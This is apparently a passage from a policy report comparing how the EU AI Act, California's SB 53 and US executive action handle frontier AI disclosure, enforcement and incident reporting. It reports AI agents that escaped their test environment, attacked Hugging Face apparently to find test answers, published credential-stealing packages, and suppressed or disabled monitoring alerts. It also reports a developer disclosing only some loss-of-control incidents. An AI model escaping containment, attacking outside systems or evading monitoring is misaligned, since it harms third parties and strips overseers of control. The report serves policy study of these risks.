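This is some evidence that users respond to documentation, which gives developers a commercial reason to provide it. It is weaker evidence that disclosure improves safety. The models did not change, and outside researchers wrote the cards, so the experiment could not show how developers behave when they must report on themselves. A detailed card may also attract users by explaining how to run the model. A more direct test of disclosure as a safety measure would be to add bad news to some cards and see whether users left and developers then fixed the problem.

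### Disclosure, accuracy and conduct

The studies measured disclosure far more often than accuracy, and none isolated the effect of disclosure on how companies build or release models.

| Subject of the study | Do companies disclose? | Is it accurate? | Do they build or release differently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Measured for 13 developers | Not tested | A few indicators record practices, such as releasing model weights, but not why they changed |
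| White House pledges | Measured for 16 companies | Some claims compared with companies' own documents | Some actions recorded, with no comparison from before the pledge |
| Frameworks published after Seoul | Content of 12 frameworks measured | Not tested | Not measured |
| AI Safety Index | Graded for nine developers | No systematic check | Conduct graded, but not the effect of disclosure |
| AB 2013 | Described for four developers | Not tested | Not measured |
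| Local Law 144, student survey | Measured for 391 employers | Not tested | Not measured |
| Local Law 144, Comptroller's audit | Possible breaches counted among 32 companies | Not the main subject | Not measured |
| Added model cards | Researchers supplied the disclosure | Not tested | Only users' downloads measured |

These studies are not fully independent of one another. Rishi Bommasani co-wrote the Transparency Index, the study of the White House pledges and the analysis of AB 2013. Shared authorship helps explain why the three use similar methods and recommend similar remedies, such as standard formats and verification.

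An evaluator with access to a company's internal records could check a random sample of its published claims against them to test their accuracy. To measure conduct, researchers would need to record practices such as how long safety testing lasts or how many releases are delayed, both before and after a disclosure rule takes effect. They would also need to account for other changes over the same period, including pressure from rivals.

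Developers can disclose more about safety while weakening their commitments. The Future of Life Institute reports that five large developers published fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. It also reports that four of them, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors did.

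## The EU AI Act: its duties and its record so far

The AI Act set the European deadlines. The EU enacted it in 2024 and has applied it in stages since. Some of its articles mainly require disclosure, while others require changes in conduct. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also require a developer to withdraw a model.

### What developers must do

The Act distinguishes an AI *model*, essentially a set of trained weights, from an AI *system*, a product that puts a model to particular uses. Article 53 covers developers of general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), these developers must document certain information for authorities and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Apart from the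 copyright policy, these duties require developers to record or share information, and the developer of a dangerous model could meet all of them.

Article 50, which covers systems, is a purer disclosure rule. Since 2 August 2026, chatbot makers have had to tell users they are dealing with AI, and people who publish deepfakes have generally had to label them. Santos and Castellanos (2026), in *EU AI Act Transparency Rules Are Now In Effect*, warn that "a label is not the same as protection", because it does little for someone shown in a fake intimate image. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent, rather than relying on labels for such images.

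Article 55 adds duties for models with *systemic risk*, those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. According to METR's guide to frontier AI laws, these are generally models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can exempt a model above the EU threshold or include one below it. Developers must evaluate models with systemic risk, assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

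Article 55 goes beyond disclosure because it also requires developers to mitigate risks. A developer that accurately reported a grave danger and did nothing about it would be in breach. But the article does not specify how far the developer must reduce the danger, so somebody has to judge how much is enough, as with SB 1047's ban on "unreasonable risk".

The Commission can overrule the developer's judgement with powers of increasing severity. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, describes most of them.

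| Article | What the Commission can do | Use against frontier developers by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Several rounds of requests |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, itself or through independent experts | None reported |
| 93 | Require a developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None reported |
| 101 | Fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | None, though Bloomberg reported preparations for formal proceedings |

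Before the Commission can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk, it must evaluate the model and find serious, well-supported grounds for concern. It can fine a developer for misleading answers as well as for unsafe conduct, which gives developers a reason to be accurate that a scorecard cannot provide.

The fines are large enough to influence a developer's decisions. For a developer with annual sales of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, so even a 1% chance of paying it costs €6 million on average. In the earlier example of the $10 million safeguard, that is more than the $5 million that customers would not pay, so the developer would have a financial reason to add the safeguard, provided the Commission imposed the fine for skipping it and not for faulty paperwork.

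The Act most resembles ordinary product-safety law in its rules for *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess borrowers or form part of a medical device. Before selling such a system, its maker must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, provide for human oversight and ensure it is appropriately accurate. The maker must also complete a conformity assessment, the procedure behind the CE mark on European toys and machinery. Unlike New York City's law on hiring algorithms, these rules would make it unlawful to sell a hiring tool that failed the requirements.

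Even these rules are less exact than a building code, because they leave the meaning of "appropriate" accuracy to technical standards. The standards were late. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package of amendments. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the proposal tied a delay in the high-risk rules to the readiness of standards and of the bodies that assess compliance. The final version postponed the rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, but did not delay the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

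The EU therefore delayed the part of the Act that most resembles a performance standard. The delay gives some support to defenders of disclosure, who argue that regulators cannot enforce a safety level before anyone knows how to measure it. But European companies had also lobbied for more time, which may partly explain the delay.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 is so general that independent experts drew up a voluntary Code of Practice on how to comply with it. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the Code's Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. It must still comply with Article 55 and convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

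A signatory to the Code writes a safety framework and gives it to the AI Office. Before putting a new model on the EU market, it also submits a report that describes the model's capabilities and safeguards and justifies the claim that the remaining risks are acceptable. Independent evaluators should normally test the model, and the Code recommends giving evaluation teams at least 20 working days of access before release. A signatory can skip outside evaluation if it considers the new model "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. That exception makes sense for minor updates, but it gives a hurried developer a reason to describe a large update as minor.

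The developer sets its own level of acceptable risk. It must explain its criteria in its framework, and the Code allows it to go ahead only if the model meets them. This is stricter than disclosure, because a signatory whose model fails must improve it or hold it back. But a model will seldom fail if the signatory's criteria are lax. The AI Office can at least challenge those criteria, whereas California's law gives no authority a comparable power.

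Most of this information goes only to the regulator. According to METR, signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Confidentiality makes sense if, as in Ding's model, public findings about capabilities make rivals speed up. But newspapers and campaigners, whose pressure made fracking companies more careful, see much less. The Code therefore depends heavily on the AI Office to read the reports critically and act on them.

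### What counts as a serious incident

A developer has to report an incident only if it meets the definition of "serious". The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* applies that definition to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. The evaluation involved roughly 1,200 AI agents, models working through tasks on their own, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

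The statutory definition applies to this case as follows:

1. It covers incidents involving an AI *system*. The first drafts of the Act dealt only with systems. Legislators added rules for models after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, but did not adapt the definition.
2. The incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four harms. These are death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.
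3. The attack killed or injured nobody, Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and there is no public evidence of a serious enough breach of fundamental rights. Only harm to property remains.
4. "Property" in this definition appears to mean physical objects, and the attack damaged none. Read literally, the Act did not require OpenAI to report it.

The definition suits a product such as a medical device, whose failures injure particular people. A frontier model can fail without injuring anybody and still reveal a serious danger, for instance by copying its own weights to an outside server. If a regulator hears about such failures only after somebody has died, incident reporting loses much of its benefit.

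The Commission has tried to fix the definition in its guidelines for model developers. Paragraph 103 extends "serious incidents" to serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure, including cyberattacks and "(self-)exfiltration" of the model's weights. The Code of Practice has a similar rule. The institute argues that both cover attacks by a model as well as on one, because a model that exfiltrates itself causes the breach. The Code also lists cyber offence among the risks developers must address.

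| Event | The Act, read literally | Guidelines and Code |
|---|---|---|
| A model contributes to somebody's death | Report | Report within 10 days |
| A model copies its weights to an outside server and nobody is hurt | Probably no report | Report within 5 days |
| Agents break into another company's computers | Probably no report | Report within 5 days if the breach is serious |
| Staff stop an escaping model before it does any damage | No report | Unclear |
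| A test shows that a model could help make a biological weapon | No report | Probably no incident report, though the model report should cover the risk |

The fix is useful but legally weak. The guidelines set out how the Commission reads the Act, and the Code is voluntary, so neither binds a court. The institute's argument relies on the purpose of the reporting duty, and EU courts do take a law's purpose into account. But a developer facing a fine could argue that the Commission cannot punish it for breaking a rule the legislature never wrote. The guidelines and the Code also don't settle what makes a breach "serious".

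A second limit is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal one that OpenAI said it did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July 2026 while the incident was under way, was also involved. The institute thinks Sol's involvement probably brought the whole incident within the Act, because an indirect role in the harm is enough. If the internal model had been the only one involved, the case for a duty to report would have been much weaker.

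Amending the Act would be the most secure solution. If it isn't amended, the institute wants the Commission to confirm that attacks by models count as reportable incidents and to clarify whether near misses do. It also suggests rewarding companies that report, perhaps by protecting them from sanctions, as aviation regulators do. California's definition of a reportable incident also has gaps.

### The first months of enforcement

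The duties on models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Its detailed rules on access to models, outside experts and proceedings that may end in a fine took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

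The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers in the EU, describes supervision before August as very cooperative. By 1 September the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), which describes the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

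OpenAI and Anthropic then came under closer scrutiny. Anthropic had also disclosed that a model under test had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. A regulator limited to reading what companies chose to publish could not have made those requests.

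*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked the two companies for more information on how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission told Bloomberg that it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had therefore fined no frontier developer under the Act.

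Four months is a short time for a regulator to build a case, and the Commission has been willing to act against an AI company under another law. In January 2026 it opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, after sexualised fake images from the Grok chatbot appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The first proceedings under the AI Act may also decide how far the Act reaches, so the Commission has reason to prepare them carefully.

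Lawyers doubt that the Commission can win a case over the summer's incidents, because both happened during testing and the Act exempts research. Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, maintains that existing law is adequate. Stanciuc says the Commission could argue that the incidents show a failure to assess risks during internal research. That argument looks stronger for models that were already on sale or about to be than for one that OpenAI never meant to release. The Act requires adversarial testing, so it would be odd if a developer could ignore the dangers of the tests.

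Staffing may limit enforcement as much as the law does. The AI Office had more than 140 staff before its new powers began, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Pisonero Hernández reports these figures in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, citing a reply by Virkkunen to a member of the European Parliament. Pour Demain, a think tank that favours strong enforcement, recommends at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, according to Lawfare. The safety unit's headcount is not strictly comparable with that target, since people outside the unit also supervise models, but 40 specialists are few for checking the safety claims of the world's leading developers.

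A panel of 60 independent scientists also advises the Office, and held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. Its advice does not replace checks on developers. Pour Demain, two other organisations and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. Uuk reports that they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Commission already has the legal power to evaluate models, so it mainly lacks people, equipment and a decision to begin.

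### Have developers changed their behaviour?

The clearest possible effect of the Act is that OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, although a literal reading of the Act might have excused it from doing so. But OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal.

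The Institute for Law & AI suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain the difference between the Hugging Face and RubyGems cases. Publicity could also explain it, since OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack publicly and so had little to gain by withholding it from a regulator. Both incidents came before the Commission could impose fines, so neither shows how developers behave when they can be fined for not reporting. A similar incident after August 2026, reported before it became public, would be much better evidence.

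The Act may also have contributed to the fuller safety frameworks that the Future of Life Institute noticed, but its effect is hard to separate from that of California's law, which took effect in January 2026, after the European duties began but before the Commission could enforce them. The developers were also building more capable models, which gave them more risks to write about. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the European duties applied. Meta expanded its framework without signing the Code, so signing cannot explain the whole change.

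Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the model reports have improved, because developers send the full versions to the AI Office. The Office could compare successive reports and check whether developers tested for longer, used more outside evaluators or delayed releases after a bad result. The developers' answers to its November questions should contain some of this evidence, though it will be self-reported.

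Delayed European launches are weaker evidence of the AI Act's effects than they first seem. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold a new Llama model from the EU because of unpredictable regulation, and Apple postponed some AI features there. Both decisions came before the Act's duties on models applied. Meta's dispute with European regulators was mainly about using personal data for training, while Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Companies may also launch later in Europe because of translation, shortages of computing power or bargaining with regulators.

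Delaying a model's European launch improves safety only if the developer uses the time to fix the model, or if the danger is confined to European users. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, launching it in France a month later than in the United States does little to protect people in France.

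## California's disclosure law in two disputed cases

SB 53 lets California fine a large developer that withholds required information, makes misleading statements about catastrophic risk or breaks its own safety framework. It does not let the state evaluate a model or order its withdrawal, as the European Commission can. Two disputes in 2026, both involving OpenAI, show when California can use the power to fine. In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its safety framework. In July OpenAI's AI agents attacked another company, and state officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the attack.

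### What the law requires

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), most duties fall on large developers.

| Duty | Who must do it | Who sees the result | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers | The public | Review every year, and publish major changes within 30 days |
| Publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses | All frontier developers | The public | By the time of release |
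| Summarise assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators | Large developers | The public | By the time of release |
| Summarise assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | The Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
| Report a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | The Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
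| Report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | A suitable authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours of discovery |

The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors, and the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight. The developer describes its approach to each subject, and no agency has to approve it.

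The public reports are due only when a developer makes a model available to outsiders. While a model stays inside the company, the state receives only a confidential summary of any risk assessment. According to the California Office of Emergency Services' *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, developers submit these summaries and their incident reports through a secure portal, which the public can also use to report incidents. The summaries and the developers' incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office must give the legislature an anonymised account of incidents every year, but only from 2027, so the public has no official count for the law's first year.

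SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue even for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and is far below the EU's maximum fine. It sets no penalty for smaller frontier developers that fail to report an incident. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the rules OpenAI wrote for itself

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model the company treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the safety framework that SB 53 now required it to follow. In the model's system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI acknowledged that there was no definitive evidence the model had reached the High threshold. The company applied the rating anyway, "activating the associated safeguards".

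The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that some of those safeguards were missing. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework called for special protection against *misalignment*, in which a model works against its developer's intentions and might deceive its developer, sabotage safety research or hide what it can do. The Midas Project argued that a High cybersecurity rating made this protection a requirement and that OpenAI did not appear to have put it in place before release.

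OpenAI disputed this reading but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra protection was needed only when a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. It had explained this interpretation in the system card it published with the model.

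The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. It added that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

OpenAI's defence has a weakness even if its reading is right, because the company treated uncertainty about the model's hacking ability as a reason for caution but did not do the same with uncertainty about its autonomy. It admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. This inconsistency may have been poor judgement without being unlawful, because SB 53 does not require a developer to resolve doubts in favour of safety.

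To fine OpenAI, the Attorney General would have to convince a court that the framework required the safeguards and that OpenAI had not applied them. If the court agreed on both points, the dispute over wording might not protect the company, because SB 53 excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith but has no similar exception for failing to follow a framework. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty or court ruling on the allegation has become public.

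A victory for the state would have established only that OpenAI broke its own rule, which the company was free to change, and not that GPT-5.3-Codex was unsafe or that the missing safeguards were the right ones. If OpenAI had first amended the framework to include its interpretation, it could have released the same model with the same safeguards, and the Midas Project would have had no breach to allege. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

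Enforcing a company's own rules also penalises precision. A developer can be caught breaking a promise to apply a named safeguard after a specified test result, but almost never a promise to apply whatever protection it considers appropriate. Public criticism has the opposite effect, since vague frameworks earn poor marks on scorecards. The Midas Project complains in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies are writing the "standards they're graded against", and says that commitments tend to give way when they conflict with a release. The group looks for violations, so its cases cannot show how often companies keep their commitments.

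Disclosure still let outsiders compare OpenAI's published framework with its system card, find an apparent contradiction and make the company explain itself within days. Developers were publishing both kinds of document before SB 53, so the law's main contribution was to turn a possible broken promise into a possible legal violation. This matters little until the state shows that it will investigate.

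The same safeguards came up again after the Hugging Face attack. A 2026 Fortune article about OpenAI's internal red lines reported that some experts doubted whether the company had properly applied its protections against misalignment to models in large-scale internal use. The two cases involved different models, so these doubts do not show that enforcement in February would have prevented the attack in July. But an official ruling would at least have clarified what OpenAI's framework required.

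### Why the Hugging Face attack was not reportable

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, apparently to find the answers to the test they were taking. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had switched off the safety filters that normally stop its models from launching cyberattacks, to measure accurately what they could do. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

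At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The statute defines a critical safety incident in four ways:

| What counts as a critical safety incident | What happened in July | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
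| Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or removes them, and this causes death or injury | The attack injured nobody | No |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | The agents carried out an autonomous cyberattack, but did not cause harm on a catastrophic scale | No |
| Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but they injured nobody | No |
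| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and so demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk" | The agents escaped from their test environment, and OpenAI did not notice for days | Probably not, but arguable |

The law's definition of catastrophic risk closely matches this kind of event, since it includes cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. But it also requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Although California counts intangible property, which the EU's definition of a serious incident apparently does not, the damage here is still far below $1 billion.

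SB 53's rule about deception is the closest fit. It excludes only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer and subvert its controls. OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, and had not asked them to leave the test environment, so the exclusion might not apply, although KQED reported that the law "expressly excludes" this kind of evaluation.

The state would still have had to show that the agents used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI rather than simply exploiting a security flaw, and that the incident demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Both questions call for judgement, and the developer answers them first, when deciding whether to file a report. Snow's conclusion is defensible, but the text did not require it.

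The vetoed SB 1047 defined incidents more broadly. The text archived by AGORA covered any incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in one of several ways, including a model acting autonomously without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls. The Hugging Face attack fits that definition much better, since SB 1047 did not require a death.

California's gap was also more deliberate than the EU's. In its September 2025 analysis of SB 53, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed an amendment that limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". The limit spares developers from reporting every failed safeguard but has the same drawback as the EU's definition.

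The law's built-in reviews may not fix this. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend yearly updates to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but the requirement does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* repeats the argument that SB 53 gathers evidence for later rules. The omission weakens this argument most, because the reporting rule missed what was probably the most informative AI safety incident of the law's first year. Legislators learned about it from OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators instead.

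State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 a strong law but that his work was not finished. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that by September he was saying Newsom should have accepted the original, broader draft.

A company could violate SB 53 through an event it does not have to report. The law required OpenAI to address the risk of a model evading oversight during internal use in its framework, and to follow that framework. If OpenAI failed to monitor its agents as it had promised in the framework, the state could seek a penalty. The state would need OpenAI's internal records to prove this failure, and SB 53 gives it no power to demand them.

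### Voluntary disclosure and OpenAI's request for a stronger law

OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible for the attack and later published a detailed account. This is some evidence that a developer will disclose a serious failure even when the law does not require it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, so OpenAI's announcement may have encouraged them.

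However, Hugging Face had already announced the breach on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI could either admit responsibility or risk somebody else identifying it as the source. Disclosing in that position is much easier than revealing an escape that no outsider has noticed. KQED pointed out that other developers' silence did not prove that their models had stayed under control.

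On 21 August OpenAI called for a stronger SB 53. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems or gaining access to confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. These amendments would add rules on how developers build and test models to a law that mostly requires disclosure.

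A year earlier, OpenAI had lobbied against the bill. It asked Governor Newsom to imagine how hard the Space Race would have been if regulation had held back California's aerospace industry (OpenAI, 2025). It also warned that young firms, unlike large ones, often could not absorb the cost of compliance.

Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, made the same point about OpenAI's own proposal. He told Fortune that expensive monitoring could create a "moat" that shields established developers from newer ones, though he also thought the protections might be necessary. His objection would be weaker if the new duties applied only to companies with revenue above $500 million, since most start-ups would be exempt, but extending the duties to every frontier developer would burden smaller rivals more.

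OpenAI's request makes sense even if the company is acting mostly out of self-interest. It said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it later paused some internal work until stronger controls were ready. A rule that imposed similar expense and delays on its rivals would reduce the disadvantage of being careful. In the race models, a penalty for rushing has this effect, but publication alone does not. OpenAI's self-interest is still a reason for someone else to write the details of the rule.

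### The Attorney General's lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, began investigating OpenAI in September and later issued a subpoena, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also alleges that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a legal category for conduct that interferes with rights the public shares.

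The complaint's caption cites the statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Its introduction relies heavily on OpenAI's public statements. It alleges that the company repeatedly promised robust monitoring and secure test environments, then tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, missed signs that agents had escaped and failed to follow its own policies. Bonta argues that the promises misled customers and the public.

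Published safety statements therefore gave the state something to sue over. A developer that had never described its safeguards would be harder to accuse of deception, though the nuisance claim could still go ahead. This supports disclosure more strongly than it supports SB 53, because the introduction refers to OpenAI's assurances in general and does not attribute them to documents that the statute required. Under SB 53, however, a large developer cannot avoid such claims by saying nothing, because it must publish a framework, and materially misleading statements about following it are themselves a violation.

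The available remedies may help explain why Bonta turned to older laws. SB 53 provides for a fine. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit seeks court orders to end the alleged practices, the surrender of profits from them, restitution, and $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted 80 violations against each, the penalties would total only $400,000. It might count many more, but orders to change how OpenAI tests its models could still matter far more than the penalties.

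The most striking allegation is that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If these numbers are right, the company had kept about two-thirds of the incidents from the public. Some may have been trivial, and it is unclear from the totals how many were as serious as the Hugging Face attack. But the gap suggests that voluntary disclosure left the public with very incomplete information, even about a company that had published a good deal about its failures.

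The larger number came out through an investigation. Even then, Bonta alleges that OpenAI obstructed his office by answering its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and by refusing to give details of every incident. He would have learned little through SB 53, because OpenAI had to report a loss of control to the state only if it met the law's narrow definition of a critical safety incident.

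OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the company's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. He said it would continue to work constructively with the Attorney General. The fact that other companies have the same problem is a weak defence against a charge of misleading the public, but it suggests that fixing OpenAI's practices alone would leave much of the danger in place. The court has not yet decided whether any of the allegations are true.

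Bonta also used OpenAI's own recent disclosures against it. He cited its October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. The October discovery may come closer than the Hugging Face attack to the kind of deception that SB 53 makes reportable, because it did not arise from a test of hacking. Outsiders cannot request any report that OpenAI filed with the state about it, because such reports are confidential.

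A private lawsuit shows the same risk for companies that speak frankly. In *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other organisations sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The complaint quotes the companies' leaders warning about catastrophe and cites a filing in which Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The companies' lawyers now have good reason to advise them to publish less. Compulsory disclosure limits how far the companies can follow that advice, but they can meet a duty to publish with much blander language.

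Officials elsewhere have also turned to general consumer law. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states. The coalition wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, according to City & State PA (2026).

### New York and Illinois

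When Newsom signed SB 53, he presented it as a blueprint for other states (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). New York and Illinois have largely followed it, with one important change each. New York's RAISE Act shortens the usual deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028.

A shorter reporting deadline helps only if the incident is reportable. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack five days after Hugging Face revealed the breach, so the main problem with California's law was its definition of a reportable incident, not its 15-day deadline.

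Audits could have made more difference in both disputes. An auditor with access to internal records could have established which safeguards OpenAI applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, which the Midas Project had to investigate through public documents. An auditor could also have checked whether OpenAI was monitoring its test environments as closely as it claimed. But a yearly audit might come months after a release, and if it checks only whether a developer followed its own framework, a company with an undemanding framework will pass.

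## US executive action from 2023 to 2026

Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier AI, so presidents have acted through executive orders, older statutes and agreements with companies. Between 2023 and 2026, the federal government first required developers to report information, then relied on voluntary testing, and then forced one developer to withdraw two models. These actions allow a rough comparison between asking developers for information and telling them what to do.

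### Compulsory reports under Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 required developers to tell the Commerce Department about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that California later adopted. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Developers had to report how they protected the model weights and what they found in *red-teaming*, tests in which people deliberately look for a model's flaws. The order did not stop a developer from releasing a model that did badly in these tests.

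The Commerce Department sent developers a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024, 88 days after the order. In September it proposed a rule to make reporting permanent, which Inside Government Contracts (2024) describes as an extension of that survey. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), would also have covered owners of large computing clusters. Companies would have had to report every quarter, and according to a legal summary on Mondaq, they could have faced criminal prosecution if they didn't.

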